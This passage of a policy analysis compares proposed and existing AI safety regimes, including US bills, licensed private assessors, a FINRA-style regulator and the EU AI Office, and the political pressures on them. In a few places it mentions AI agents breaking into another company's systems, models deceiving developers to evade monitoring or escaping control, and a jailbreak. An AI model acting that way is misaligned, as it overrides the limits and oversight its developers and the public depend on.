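| Executive agency, such as the FTC | Power to make rules, decide cases and sue; fixed terms and voting rules | Leaders whom the president cannot fire at will |
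| Advisory panel, such as MedPAC or the Preventive Services Task Force | Independence if it only advises Congress; binding effect if an accountable official can fire its members and block its advice | Binding effect without that control, unless its members go through Senate confirmation |
| Supervised private body, such as FINRA | Its own leaders, staff and money; power to propose rules and discipline members | The final decision on binding rules; probably also the power to expel a firm before a government agency can review the case |
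| Central bank, meaning the Federal Reserve | Final decisions on interest rates; its own budget; governors whom the president can fire only for cause, after a chance to respond | Possibly, new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy |

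## Who sets AI safety standards now, and what binding bodies are proposed?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models still write most of their own safety standards. The United States and Britain each have a government office that tests these models, but neither office can issue binding rules or stop a release. The European Union has binding rules, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. In Washington, members of Congress, AI companies and reportedly the Treasury have proposed new bodies with binding powers. Most of these bodies would answer to officials whom the president can fire.

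### Three government offices

The American office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards but does not regulate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that CAISI exists by decision of the commerce secretary, not by statute. A later secretary could therefore close it without asking Congress. CAISI tests AI models by agreement with their developers.

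Several bills would give the office a legal basis. One, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would order the secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Another proposal would have the secretary appoint the center's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A statute would make the office harder to abolish, but its director would be no more independent than before if the secretary could dismiss the director at will.

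Britain's AI Security Institute also has no founding statute. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control its budget and staff, and it too relies on developers' cooperation. The Climate Change Committee can only advise, but even it has a stronger legal position, because an act of Parliament obliges ministers to respond to its advice.

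The EU AI Office has much more power. The European Commission created it within its own staff in January 2024. The EU's AI Act then made the Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, order developers to reduce serious risks and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

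The strictest European rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change this threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. This override is much easier to use than the one for IPAB's proposals, because either institution can block a change alone.

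The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency, so it is not limited by the Meroni doctrine, which restricts what powers can be delegated to outside bodies. It is also not independent of the Commission, although the EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. Independent experts drafted the 2025 code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, but signing it is voluntary.

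### Voluntary arrangements in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (each law or bill defines the term differently). The order asked developers to submit these models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests, so outsiders cannot check what standard the government applies.

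The order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use. The administration also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

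The Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing regime. That seems fair, since the government twice decided who could use a new model. But a licensing law would normally tell companies what they have to prove and how to appeal, whereas here they had to negotiate. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

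In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for regulation later, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In early December a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company that missed the deadline would break no law, but the government showed in June that it can create difficulties for a developer without passing one.

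The binding American rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier safety laws. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but leaves them much freedom over what the plan contains.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three groups with increasingly strict duties:

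| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does |
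| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed organization to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Even if nobody had been hurt, a company would have to report losing control of a model, or a model that deceived it to get around its monitoring, if this clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe. Breaking the reporting and transparency rules could cost up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

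The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety plans. These requirements would bind companies, but they would mostly cover what a plan has to include. Each developer would still choose its own thresholds for deciding whether a model has become dangerous. This helps explain why *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised bill as having no binding federal safety standards.

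The original bill contains one general test of safety, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means a single incident in which a model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

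Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1.3 billion at $13 million a life, which is close to the figure US regulators use, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $130 billion and the model fails. Nobody has a reliable way to tell these two probabilities apart for an accident that has never happened, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions. They could also disagree about whether to weigh deaths against benefits in this way, since the bill does not prescribe a formula.

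This instruction is much vaguer than IPAB's savings formula. An assessor who followed it would make the kind of decision about society's values that Paul Tucker thinks unelected experts should not make.

The definition of a frontier model is precise but may become outdated. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If better methods cut the calculations needed by two-thirds, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous.

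WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would be a real power to stop a model, but a cabinet member would hold it. The Under Secretary could consult expert panels, but only about licensing the organizations that assess developers.

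The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. A revised version would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law, according to a summary by Trahan dated November 19 and reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revision by early December, so the bill may have lost its main Republican supporter because of the change.

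### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a licensed private body that assesses whether an AI developer or system meets set safety criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would make developers fix problems. The applicant would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry.

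Each very large developer would then hire an IVO and give it access to the records, staff and systems it needed. The IVO would report at least every six months, and its assessment would include models the developer uses only internally. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

Fathom, which advocates this approach, likes that the law would not fix one method of testing. Several IVOs could compete to develop better tests, and the government could revoke the license of any that did poor work. This is an advantage over writing tests into a statute, which Congress might take years to update.

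But competition can also make assessors less strict. The developer chooses its IVO, so an IVO that finds too many problems may lose the contract to a more lenient rival. Credit rating agencies had this incentive before the 2008 financial crisis because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The pressure could be worse in AI because IVOs would have so few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. An IVO might depend on one of them for nearly all its income.

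The bill includes safeguards against capture. IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they remained independent of the companies they assess, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The licensing rules also give an IVO a reason to report problems. It can lose its license if a developer's precautions prove inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough solution that the developer failed to adopt.

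This threat will work only if somebody finds out that the IVO was too lenient. Suppose a lax assessment leaves a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. After ten years there is about a 90 percent chance that nothing has happened, and the IVO may have gained a reputation for being easy to work with. The Under Secretary could revoke the IVO's license without waiting for a catastrophe, for example if it had strayed seriously from its plan or its methods had become obsolete. But detecting such problems would require staff who could check the IVO's work, and the more closely they checked, the more of the assessment the government would be doing itself.

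The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few labs to examine, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry of assessors that would have to be built from nothing. But government assessors would work for the president. An IVO's staff would have less to fear from the White House, though the Under Secretary could still take away their employer's license.

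Assessors would have much less incentive to be lenient if someone other than the developer chose them. For example, the government could assign IVOs to developers at random and pay the IVOs from an industry levy. IVOs would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the companies, but the regulator could also control them more easily.

### Bills that would go further

In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called for independent monitors inside every frontier AI company. He then introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on IVOs for testing. The biggest difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model unless the Commerce Secretary steps in, while the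 MONITOR Act makes it wait for permission. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore let too many models through under the FRONTIER Act and delay nearly all of them under the MONITOR Act.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill of the same name about sexually abusive images.) The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if a model's unintended actions harmed other people.

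The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban AI research done entirely by AI. These would be very large powers for an office that currently has no statute, though the draft states them as clearly as courts now expect. Applying them would be harder because, although CAISI could measure how many chips a company uses, there is no agreed unit for the growth of a model's capabilities.

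Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. The original FRONTIER Act would also have taken at least 18 months if the Under Secretary and the largest developers had used all the time allowed. The Under Secretary had six months to write the licensing rules, and the developers then had a year from the first suitable license to hire an IVO.

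Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed two bodies. His July bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST to develop tests for frontier models. The bill defines these models by how well they perform dangerous tasks, not by how much computation went into them (U.S. Senate, 2026). That avoids the problem with the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but nobody can know whether a model is covered until someone tests it. Developers would have to give the government access to their models for testing. However, King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that developers could release a model even if the NSA had not finished testing it within the 21 days allowed.

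In September Warner tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would put an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. A Republican senator blocked the attempt (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Other bills would give the power to different departments. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

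Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The bill's trigger is so precise that it might not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

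A bipartisan Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Congress would have to approve any new definition of which systems the bill covers. This reverses the European arrangement, in which a new threshold stands unless legislators object. The bill would give Congress more control, but an outdated definition would stay in force until Congress approved a new one.

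Anthropic has circulated a draft bill too. It would also rely on independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But to halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other department could suspend a model at all, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

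Anthropic has an interest in such a rule because it lost the use of its best models for nearly three weeks in June. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi accused the company of putting its business ahead of safety. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock added that someone who cares about safety might still want to limit rulemaking and shutdown powers, because they are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes.

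Much of the disagreement between the bills is over whether a judge or a cabinet secretary should decide. A president would find it harder to influence a judge, but a judge would be slower and know less about AI. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly cannot give the decision to a commission whose members are protected from removal by the president.

### A private regulator modeled on FINRA

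Some people hope to avoid this by giving much of the work to a private body like FINRA, which regulates securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June 2026 Google proposed such a body for AI. In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI lab DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running by the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it.

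In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas recounts this history and offers the most complete design. Thomas, a recent law graduate who had proposed the idea in April, argues that his version would recover some of the independence federal agencies have lost, because the president could not fire the directors of a private nonprofit.

**Membership.** Every developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join the body, which for now means only a handful. The government agency supervising the body would update this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas would not give members this power because they could use it to burden a new competitor or deny it a vote. Foreign companies would have to meet the same safety rules but could not vote.

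Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Developers would jointly elect the industry members, so that no company had a seat of its own.

A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independent ones. On a board of FINRA's size, a candidate could have the votes of all 12 independent members and 5 of the 10 industry members and still lose. Thomas wants independent members whom the industry respects, but this rule would let the industry reject anybody it expected to be strict. It could also leave seats empty, because the supervisor could veto candidates but not force the board to accept one. If three independent seats were vacant, industry members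 would outnumber independent members 10 to 9, unless departing members stayed until somebody replaced them.

The body's technical staff would draft the rules and its board would approve them, but they would take effect only if the supervisor also approved. The supervisor's approval is needed because of constitutional limits on private regulators, which critics are also using to challenge FINRA. The supervisor could request a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas borrows this from two existing arrangements. The federal energy regulator can order the private body in charge of the power grid to propose a rule but cannot punish a poor answer, while the SEC can directly change the rules of the bodies it supervises. He thinks that without such pressure, the members would write only the minimum the law required.

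He would limit the supervisor's edits to listed subjects, require it to give reasons and let the body challenge it in court.

**Enforcement.** Models would have to pass safety tests before a developer could use or release them. Separate enforcement staff would examine how companies chose their data, trained their models and monitored them after release. The body would try to settle most violations and could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The supervisor would handle the worst violations and could impose large fines or suspend a model already in use.

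Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum percentage for the levy, and the body would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval. Skilled AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, far more than the government normally pays. On $100 billion of computing, for example, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise $200 million, enough to pay 200 of them.

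Thomas proposes making the supervisor a new agency in the Commerce Department, built around CAISI's testing staff. He considered the SEC, which Bessent's plan reportedly favors, but it lacks experts who could judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

A president could still have considerable control over the body through its supervisor, which could reject or edit the rules, veto new board members and refuse to approve the budget. Legal limits on the supervisor's edits would reduce that control if judges enforced them promptly. The body's independence from the president would depend on whether the supervisor used its powers sparingly, as the SEC usually has with FINRA.

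The most obvious objection to such a regulator is that industry would fund it. A levy on computing is better than fees from individual developers, because no single company could threaten to stop paying. But the levy would still come from companies with a stake in the rules, since Google sells computing power and develops frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon sell it and have invested heavily in AI developers. These companies would also lobby Congress over the size of the levy. Reliance on the industry's expertise may be a greater danger, because developers would lend staff to the committees that draft the rules, and the body's employees could expect good job offers from the companies they examine.

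Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure much of what the body would regulate. FINRA can check whether a broker overcharged a customer or misused a client's money because it has records to examine and people generally agree on what counts as a violation. There is no comparable agreement on how to show that an AI model is safe. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are getting harder to oversee and their behavior harder to explain. An industry body would have to both define safety and judge whether its members were safe. It might choose tests that its members could already pass, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had chosen the wrong ones.

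This problem is a reason to be careful about giving any body's first tests permanent legal force. A government agency or an IVO would face it too, so it doesn't favor either of them. Thomas's arrangement has some advantage in dealing with it, since the supervisor could demand a new rule without going back to Congress.

He admits that Congress could in principle give a government agency the same advantages, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. But he says Congress never does this for agencies, while it has repeatedly done it for private regulators in fields such as finance, electricity and horseracing. This is a fairly good practical argument for the model, but it is more about the government's hiring rules than about who ought to regulate AI.

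Foreign models would still be hard to regulate. American cloud companies could refuse to host a foreign model that the body had not approved, but anybody can download an "open-weight" model and run it on their own machines. Thomas would let companies deploy open-weight models only from a government list of tested models, and accepts that this would work better for businesses than for individuals.

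### Who could overrule the regulator?

Congress could override the new regulations without changing the laws behind them. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it can cancel a federal agency's new rule with a fast-track resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The president must sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto. Congress would not have to replace the rule, whereas it was supposed to find equal savings when it rejected IPAB's proposals. The agency could then issue a substantially similar rule only if a new law authorized it.

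A president would normally veto a resolution against his own administration's rule, so this override works mainly after a new president takes office. It also applies only to general rules, not to a decision to block a particular model. To reverse such a decision, a developer would have to go to court or persuade the administration to withdraw it.

The table compares the main proposals, with the EU's existing system for reference. Courts could review most of the bodies' decisions and legislatures could always amend the law, so the last column lists only other kinds of override. A dash marks a point that the sources cited above do not settle.

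| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who can block a model | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary for safety plans; developers for their own risk thresholds | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary | Developers hire IVOs; fees cover the registry | Congress, for new regulations |
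| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | The regulator, by withholding approval | — | — | Congress, for new regulations |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government, including CAISI | Commerce Secretary | — | — | Congress, for new regulations |
| Warner's bills | Risk Board at NIST (July); AI Safety Board in Commerce (September) | Nobody, if testing runs late under the July bill | — | — | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, for shutdown methods | Homeland Security, after an incident | President, with Senate consent, for the department's secretary | — | Congress, for new regulations |
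| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy Department, through required testing | President, with Senate consent, for the department's secretary | — | Congress must approve a new definition of covered systems |
| Anthropic's draft | Mostly developers, checked by evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | — | Developers may pay evaluators | — |
| Google, Hassabis and Treasury plans | A FINRA-style body | Enforcement largely undecided | — | Industry, in Hassabis's plan | The supervisor; the SEC in the Treasury plan |
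| Thomas's design | The private body, with the supervisor's approval | The body before release; the supervisor afterward | The board, though the supervisor can veto new members | Levy on computing power | The supervisor |
| EU AI Act (in force) | EU law and the Commission | The Commission | The Commission, for the AI Office's staff | Mainly the EU budget | Parliament or the Council, for a new threshold |

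## How would the same pressures act on an AI safety body?

The United States has no AI safety body with binding powers, so there is no record of how politicians treat one. But in 2026 the pressures that weakened or destroyed earlier expert bodies were already shaping the debate over AI. Some of these pressures look weaker for AI than they were for Medicare, though the president would have much more power over a new board.

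### Legislators guarding their power

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".

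IPAB's opponents also complained that it had too much authority, but they wanted Congress to keep making the decisions, whereas Cruz wanted to involve the courts. Cruz also had a simpler reason to object, because Warner was trying to go around the committee Cruz leads while Cruz was writing his own AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. That morning Everett and Gold had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz has also disliked much milder measures than Warner's. At a hearing described by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he called official guidance documents "something out of Orwell".

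Some legislators object even when a bill gives the government hardly any new power. Two weeks earlier John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried to pass a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into advanced models, but letting the companies decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it and suggested a committee to study the risks instead, as News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Paul worried that the requirement would reach ordinary software, such as programs that help doctors prescribe drugs, so a less powerful regulator would not have satisfied him.

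Congressional committees also protect their jurisdiction. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. After the November election, some Democrats who will lead committees next year lobbied against creating a special AI panel because it would take work away from them.

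A narrow mandate is the most direct answer to these worries. Congress could limit a board to a few dangers, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and models that escape their developers' control. A doctor's prescription software would then plainly be outside its authority. But the board could do nothing about a danger Congress had failed to list, and unlisted dangers seem likely in AI.

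Congress could also limit itself to an all-or-nothing vote on each standard. Such votes kept base closure lists intact because no member could rescue a single base. For AI, they would stop a senator from exempting a company in their own state. But unlike a closure list, a standard doesn't bundle separate losses together. If one clause were badly drafted, Congress would have to accept the mistake or reject the whole standard. The rule also wouldn't stop a later Congress from passing the exemption as an ordinary law.

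### A president who prefers discretion

On the day Cruz objected, President Trump had lunch with the heads of several leading AI companies. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust them to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* also reports that he promised never to stifle AI's growth and claimed that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. He has a point, since hacking and fraud are crimes with or without AI. But prosecutors normally act after the damage is done, and it may be unclear who committed a crime when a model does something its developer never intended.

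His administration had intervened directly in June. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9, after testing it with the government and getting its approval, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees, after officials learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone. It said the jailbreak had revealed only minor security flaws that other public models could also find.

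Lutnick relied partly on a power from a 2018 export control law that the Commerce Department had never used. Export specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models over the internet and nobody ships them abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls both parts of the legal theory novel.

Earlier in the year the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials may have had a good reason for the June order, but outsiders had no published standard to compare it with, so they could not rule out retaliation.

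A president who goes easy on the AI industry in general but comes down hard on one company loses that discretion when Congress writes a standard into law, even if he agrees with the standard. This gives presidents of either party a reason to resist an independent AI board, or to control it.

In a August letter to the administration, published by Sen. Mark Warner's office, five Democratic senators asked for the usual protections for companies: notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and a way to appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release. The protections would make it harder to single out one company, but they take time. If a model can help somebody attack a power grid, people could use it for that during a week of notice. Congress could let officials act at once and require a judge to confirm the order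 within, say, 14 days.

The president would have less control over a private board's decisions because he could not fire its directors. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer supports such a body but warns about capture, because FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms while an AI version might start with a handful. He would therefore let a government supervisor rewrite the rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. Courts seem likely to insist on something like this. FINRA changed its procedures after losing part of its legal dispute with the broker Alpine Securities, and in April 2026 a federal judge rejected Alpine's wider challenge. But the president would regain control as the supervisor took on more of the work.

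### Firms with money at stake

Two networks of political funds, both backed by people and companies in the AI industry, fought over regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
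| Leading donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for him |

The success rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores's race is a better test of the two networks. He had written New York's AI safety law, and he lost even though the group supporting him spent almost twice as much as the group opposing him. His defeat also hurt the winners, because OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. Hashim and Irwin noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that the group then reported no new donations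 for a quarter. It also spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favor of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

At least some of Public First's money comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* puts the contribution from Anthropic, one of the companies a new board would regulate, at $40 million. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also prefer ones that suit it better than they suit its competitors.

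Hospitals and doctors in nearly every district opposed IPAB, but only a few companies build frontier models, and they employ people in relatively few places. Money can make up for some of that limited local presence. Spending linked to Leading the Future had reached 36 House and Senate races before the election was over, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

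AI companies that oppose regulation benefit most from how hard it is to pass a law. They need to stop a bill at only one point, either in one chamber or at the president's desk. If Congress created a board whose standards took effect automatically, supporters of regulation would gain this advantage, because the companies would need a new law to block a standard. Companies therefore have a strong reason to spend heavily before a board exists, and to focus on details such as which models it would cover and how quickly it could act.

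A board can also reduce opposition by acting before a model comes out. Once a model is public, blocking it takes something away from people who have built their work around it, as happened to Fable 5's users in June. Before release, only the developer knows what it is losing. But acting early also hides some of the harm from a bad decision. For example, if the board wrongly delays a model that would have helped researchers find a drug, the patients who needed that drug won't know to complain.

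### Empty seats and withheld money

An agency can be short of money even when Congress supports its work. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces limits on AI chip exports. Both parties often supported those limits, but the bureau had outdated computers and too little money, and it faced a possible budget cut. Several of the new AI bills would put their regulator in the Commerce Department too.

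The government's AI testing office, CAISI, has already faced some neglect. Industry sources told *The New York Times* that the Trump administration had "sidelined" it, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). But the office remained active, and announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the day after the newspaper reported on new plans for vetting models.

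A levy on the industry would protect a board from annual fights over its budget and help it keep its staff, but it wouldn't ensure that they stood up to political pressure. The accounting standards board had this kind of protection and still gave way to a House subcommittee. A levy also gives the companies that pay it a reason to expect influence.

No AI board exists yet, but politicians could stop one by leaving its seats empty, as senators did with the veterans' hospital commission. Congress mostly cannot prevent this by naming a government board's first members in the statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot appoint the officials who enforce federal law. It could give seats to people who already hold a government post, such as the director of NIST, but the president controls most of those officials. Congress might have more freedom to name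 the first directors of a private board, but the more control it kept over them, the more likely a court would be to treat the board as part of the government.

A default rule is more promising. The law can specify what happens if the board has too few members to vote, and the details determine who would want the seats filled:

- **The commerce secretary takes over.** The work continues, but a president gains power by leaving seats empty. IPAB had this problem.
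- **The last standard stays in force.** Nobody gains much at first. But a standard for AI may be out of date within a year or two.
- **Nobody can release a new frontier model.** Developers would press the Senate to confirm members quickly. But a president could stop the whole industry by firing a few people, and then bargain with each company over exceptions.
- **A licensed outside assessor decides for the time being.** This avoids both a takeover and a shutdown, though developers who like their assessors would be happy to wait.

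The last of these seems the least dangerous, provided that somebody other than the developer chooses the assessor.

### The dispute over state law

Cruz also complained that Warner's bill ignored the "burgeoning patchwork" of state AI laws. Companies would rather follow one national rule than dozens of different ones. Colorado alone passed a broad AI law in 2024, rewrote it in 2026, and separately added rules for chatbots.

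Congress can solve this by overriding state laws, which is called preemption. It tried in 2025, but Republicans were divided and the attempt failed, according to Semafor. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and withhold some of their federal money, including broadband funds, as Mollenkamp reported in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

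The draft Great American AI Act was a compromise. It would have displaced state laws on how developers build models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the ban. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, said the draft would affect a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-made content.

A safety board could also use this dispute to win supporters. A national rule could give AI companies a reason to defend the board, just as federal money gives Maryland's hospitals a reason to defend their price commission, but only if Congress displaced state rules only while the board was operating. If the law displaced state rules permanently and a later president removed the board's members, companies would face neither a federal standard nor a state one, and they would have a strong incentive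 to oppose new appointments.

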